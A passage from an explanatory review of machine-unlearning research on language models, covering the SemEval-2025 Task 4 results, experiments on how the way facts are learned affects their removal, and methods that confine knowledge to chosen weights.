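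*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark. The 24 teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on texts the teams had not seen. The table shows results for the five best entries on the 7-billion-parameter model. "Removed" is 100 minus the score on the forget set, and "kept" is the score on the retain set, so higher is better in every column.

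| Team and test | Novels: removed | Novels: kept | Invented people: removed | Invented people: kept | Real people: removed | Real people: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA, continuation | 96.3 | 49.3 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 55.6 |
| AILS-NTUA, questions | 96.6 | 75.8 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 95.1 | 84.4 |
| ZJUKLAB, continuation | 99.2 | 67.1 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 99.0 | 81.5 |
| ZJUKLAB, questions | 100.0 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 79.9 | 100.0 | 69.6 |
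| YNU, continuation | 96.3 | 89.6 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| YNU, questions | 99.2 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.3 | 97.0 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus, continuation | 59.4 | 48.5 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 91.6 | 14.5 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus, questions | 41.5 | 58.2 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei, continuation | 58.7 | 50.2 | 63.4 | 39.2 | 63.7 | 42.8 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei, questions | 60.3 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 45.2 |

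The top three teams all used versions of gradient difference. AILS-NTUA applied it through LoRA to small samples of the forget set, mixed with a larger amount of retained text. ZJUKLAB merged two models that had undergone different amounts of unlearning. YNU trained on random answers and then alternated between the forget set and the retain set.

These three teams removed at least 90 per cent of every kind of text, so the kinds differed mainly in how much of the retained material survived. The retained details about invented people survived best. The organisers conclude that this kind is relatively easy because it mostly involves short factual answers. That explanation fits the questions better than the continuations, where the model also has to reproduce the text around the details. Alternatively, the biographies may be more predictable because each one is built from the same list of details.

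The entry from Mr. Snuffleupagus, which used RMU on three layers, had very different results. It removed nearly everything about the invented people it had to forget, but it also lost most of what it should have kept about the others. It removed less of the novels it had to forget and kept more of the other novels. The model probably represents invented biographies in similar ways, so a method that scrambles its internal state for one may scramble it for all. The last entry, which used a different formula for the unlearning loss, was hardly selective for any kind of text. The ranking of the kinds of text therefore depends partly on the method, even when the model, the training and the tests are the same.

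None of the methods the organisers describe is a ROME-style edit, but several changed only part of the model. Lacuna Inc. and DUTir selected individual parameters, and Mr. Snuffleupagus chose three layers based on validation results. SHA256 came closest to a localised edit. It used causal mediation, a relative of causal tracing, to select the first five layers and applied gradient difference only there. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its overall score of 0.711 would have beaten the winner's 0.706. But unlearning reduced the model's MMLU accuracy from 49.4 to 27.5 per cent, so the organisers disqualified the entry. The published breakdown by kind of text doesn't include it because it covers only the top five teams.

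### What the shared benchmark leaves unequal

The competition avoids several differences that complicate other comparisons. The same model learned all the texts during fine-tuning and could recite all of them before unlearning began. But the three kinds of text still differ in more than subject matter.

The texts vary in length and format. The novels are continuous narratives, while the invented biographies are built around a fixed set of details. A language model wrote the questions about novels and real people to suit each text, but the questions about invented people follow templates such as "What is the birth date of John Smith?" A method trained on the template can learn to block or preserve a whole class of questions.

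The real biographies also come from Dolma, a corpus on which OLMo was pretrained, so the model had been trained on them before fine-tuning. Its pretraining data may also have included other text about the same people. There is little sign that this earlier exposure made facts much harder to suppress. On the questions, the top three teams removed 95 to 100 per cent of the real biographies and 97 to 100 per cent of the novels. This is weak evidence about removal because the model had just learned the real biographies again in fine-tuning, and no one retrained the models to test which information would return.

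The competition did include a membership inference test, which asks whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data. If $a$ is the probability that the attacker ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, the score is

$$1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

A score of 1 means the attacker can only guess. AILS-NTUA scored 0.847 and ZJUKLAB 0.048, although ZJUKLAB's model answered none of the questions about the forget set. A score that low means $a$ was about 0.98 or 0.02. The unlearned texts stood out either because the model still assigned them high probability or because unlearning had made them unusually improbable, and the score doesn't show which. The test used only the real biographies, so it can't be used to compare kinds of information.

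### Sentences and passages

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) keeps the facts the same and changes only the text used to teach them. Its main dataset contains 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who their fathers are and where they were born. The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on different versions of this dataset. Some versions gave each fact in one sentence, some gave it in three differently worded sentences, and others gave it in a short passage covering all the facts about one person.

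They then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts with two methods. One was gradient ascent. The other, known as a task vector, trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta)$$

A larger $\alpha$ means stronger unlearning. For each method, the researchers plotted how much of the knowledge meant to be kept remained as the target knowledge declined, with both rescaled to start at 1. The area under this curve is 0.5 if the model loses both at the same rate, and close to 1 if it loses only the target.

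Varied wording usually made later removal more selective. By the researchers' count, models trained on three wordings did at least as well as the others in 44 of 48 comparisons, though these aren't independent because each of the 24 experiments supplied two scores. The models trained on three wordings also learned the facts better. In Llama 2, the average probability of the right answer in an unfamiliar sentence was 0.68 after training on three wordings and 0.47 after training on one. Learning a fact more thoroughly therefore doesn't necessarily make it harder to remove. Perhaps a model trained on several wordings is more likely to rely on a single association shared by all of them, although three wordings also provide more text about each fact.

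Passages had a much larger effect. The table averages the published areas across the three models and both methods, using only experiments where the forget set consisted of newly written sentences.

| How the model learned the facts | What it had to forget | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences, one wording | 100 random facts | 0.63 |
| Separate sentences, three wordings | 100 random facts | 0.64 |
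| Ordinary passages | 100 random facts | 0.50 |
| Ordinary passages | Everything about 12 people | 0.55 |
| Passages made of independent sentences | 100 random facts | 0.61 |

Varied wording gives almost no benefit in these experiments. It helps more when the forget set reuses the original training sentences, where the average area rises from 0.58 to 0.63.

At 0.50, the model that learned from passages lost the retained facts as quickly as the target ones. Unlearning with sentences that state only the target fact mostly worked slightly worse than unlearning with the original passages, so the presence of retained facts in the unlearning text cannot fully explain this loss. The facts must therefore have become entangled at least partly while the model was learning them. An ordinary passage may give a man's birthplace in one sentence and mention his wife and four children in another, and the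 model learns to use each detail as a cue for the next.

Wu and colleagues tested this account in two ways. When they chose whole people to forget, so that no passage contained both targets and retained facts, removal became more selective in all 18 experiments. When they rebuilt each passage from independent sentences, such as "Parker Ross is the wife of Richard Perry", the result was almost the same as when the model learned from separate sentences, even though targets and retained facts still shared a passage. How a passage connects its facts seems to matter more than whether the facts share a passage.

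This is strong evidence for entanglement, because the facts and the test stay the same while the difficulty of removal changes. It also means that the difficulty doesn't depend only on the kind of information. Marta Kellner's birthplace might be fairly easy to remove if the model learned it from a list, and much harder if it learned it from an article about her life. However, the experiments cover only fine-tuned facts and two unlearning methods, neither of which is a localised edit.

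### Single facts and whole people

According to the breadth explanation, a single fact should be easier to remove than everything about a person. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) applies the same methods to both tasks. Its dataset contains 1,000 invented actors and film directors in five languages, with 20 facts about each. The model must forget everything about some people in one version, and only some of the facts about a person in the other.

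The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the wording of the model's answers matches that of the correct ones. The reference model learned only the retained facts. It still scores about 30 on the facts to be removed because its wrong answers share many words with the right ones.

| Method | Whole people: forget set | Whole people: retain set | Single facts: forget set | Single facts: retain set |
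|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Reference model | 29.2 | 86.3 | 31.3 | 83.6 |
| Gradient difference | 63.8 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| KL minimisation | 38.1 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Training to refuse | 0.1 | 92.3 | 65.4 | 89.8 |

Removing single facts was harder than removing everything about a person. On single facts, gradient difference and KL minimisation left the model about as accurate on the facts it should have forgotten as on those it should have kept. Training the model to refuse worked almost perfectly for whole people, at least on the surface, but far less well for single facts.

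Every question in the dataset includes the person's full name. The model can forget a whole person by learning to refuse whenever that name appears, but to forget only their address, it also has to use the rest of the question. ROME has a similar difficulty because its keys identify only the subject.

The pattern was much weaker in a 3-billion-parameter model, where gradient difference and KL minimisation did about equally well on both tasks. Training to refuse again appeared to work better on whole people than on single facts, but four of its published single-fact scores are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, which may be a copying error.

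The results from the smaller model and from forgetting 12 whole people suggest that the size of a target matters less than whether it has a clear boundary, such as the one a person's name provides. Hazardous knowledge is broad and has no clear boundary, so the difficulty of removing it can't be attributed to breadth alone.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

The most direct comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge used models that process images as well as text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones. LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) had already learned the real subjects in pretraining. The researchers taught them the invented ones by fine-tuning, then applied the same unlearning methods with the same settings to both kinds of subject.

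With NPO, the models' performance on fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while their performance on pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller on average across eight unlearning methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others ruined the model. The direction of the gap agrees with Li and colleagues' tentative conclusion that basic unlearning methods work better on fine-tuned facts, and with Deeb and Roger's warning about tests that use such facts.

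The researchers also offer a proof that pretrained knowledge must cost more to remove. If the target entered the model through fine-tuning, restoring the original weights removes it without harming anything that the original model knew. For pretrained knowledge, suppose that the target's score must fall by $\gamma$ and that moving the weights by one unit can lower it by at most $K$. The weights must then move by at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that retained knowledge gets worse with the square of the distance moved, at a rate set by $\mu$, and that small changes can improve it at a rate of no more than $\varepsilon_0$. The loss of retained knowledge is then at least

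$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive as long as $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough. If $\varepsilon_0$ is close to zero, doubling the required amount of forgetting roughly quadruples the minimum damage.

The proof assumes that any large enough change to the weights harms retained knowledge. This rules out a change that removes the target and leaves everything else intact, which is what a localised edit tries to find. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and describe the result as conditional. The result for fine-tuned knowledge is also less general than it looks, because restoring the original weights erases everything learned in fine-tuning, while benchmarks such as TOFU require a model to keep most of it.

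The experiment has a similar limitation because the researchers used LoRA both to teach the invented subjects and to remove knowledge. They note that training all the weights may produce different results. A small change to the weights may be unusually easy to cancel with another small change. Famous landmarks also probably appeared many times and in many contexts in the models' training data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training stage from the effects of amount of exposure and entanglement.

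Results for the same models can depend heavily on the test. After RMU, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 88.8 to 2.5 per cent when the question showed a picture of the target, but only from 86.3 to 83.9 per cent when it named the target in words. RMU had broken the link between the picture and the knowledge but left the knowledge in place. The learning rate also mattered in LLaVA, where RMU clearly beat KL minimisation at one rate and clearly lost to it at a rate five times higher.

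### Confining material to chosen weights

Researchers can test whether storage affects removal by choosing where a model stores a piece of information and then checking whether it becomes easier to remove. LACUNA does this with personal details. Other methods confine information to chosen weights during pretraining so that a developer can later delete those weights.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) lets the model process text normally but restricts which weights learn from it. For a chosen piece of text with loss $L$, the training step becomes

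$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is a mask that is 1 for the designated weights and 0 for the rest. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers did this for 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". They directed learning from these tokens to 80 feed-forward dimensions in each of the first eight layers.

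With those dimensions removed, and even after retraining on virology text, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on WMDP's biology documents and 0.032 higher on general educational text. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 20 per cent on the biology documents and 3 per cent on the general text. The removal affected much more than the 20 tokens, which suggests that related knowledge had collected in the same dimensions. But a 20 per cent increase is much smaller than total ignorance of biology would produce, and loss doesn't show which questions the model could still answer.

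*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops this approach into selective gradient masking. In tests on an artificial bilingual dataset and on Wikipedia biology articles, the method balanced forgetting and retention better than both earlier routing methods and leaving the target documents out of training. Unlike ordinary unlearning methods, it also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The training documents don't have to be labelled perfectly. In the bilingual test, very little information from unlabelled target documents leaked into the other weights. The method makes training less efficient.

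Confining the updates isn't always enough. *Memorization Sinks* tried a similar mask on repeated stories, and the model learned more slowly because its general weights couldn't learn from those stories. Deleting the designated neurons also harmed the model, more so the longer it had trained. Those neurons had been active while the rest of the model learned, so it had come to depend on them.

The paper's own method lets the general neurons learn from every document. Each document also has an identifier that switches on a particular selection of additional neurons, the "sinks". Details specific to that document tend to build up in its sinks, because most other documents don't overwrite them. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks. In the small story model, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of the level in a model that had never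 memorised them, and did little harm to general performance. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, it closed at least half of the gap between repeated and unseen stories.

These experiments show that where a model learns something can affect how easily it is removed. They don't show that storage explains the differences between phone numbers, encyclopaedic facts and novels in ordinary models, because nobody has confined all of these to equally sized sets of weights and compared the results. Simple masking also failed on stories, which suggests that information can remain entangled even when it is stored separately. Masking may work better for virology because the topic has less in common with the rest of the training data than one children's story has with another.

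In practice, these methods also require a developer to identify the material before training. Routing needs a list of tokens, selective masking needs labelled documents, and the sinks need the same identifier each time a document reappears. The sinks still worked when 10 per cent of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well when half were. A developer can decide in advance to isolate virology, but can't know which people will ask for deletion. Wu and colleagues point out that some celebrities may want a model to forget what Wikipedia says about their families, while others are happy for it to remain. A request from Marta Kellner would probably arrive after training, when her phone number was already in weights that nobody had set aside for it.
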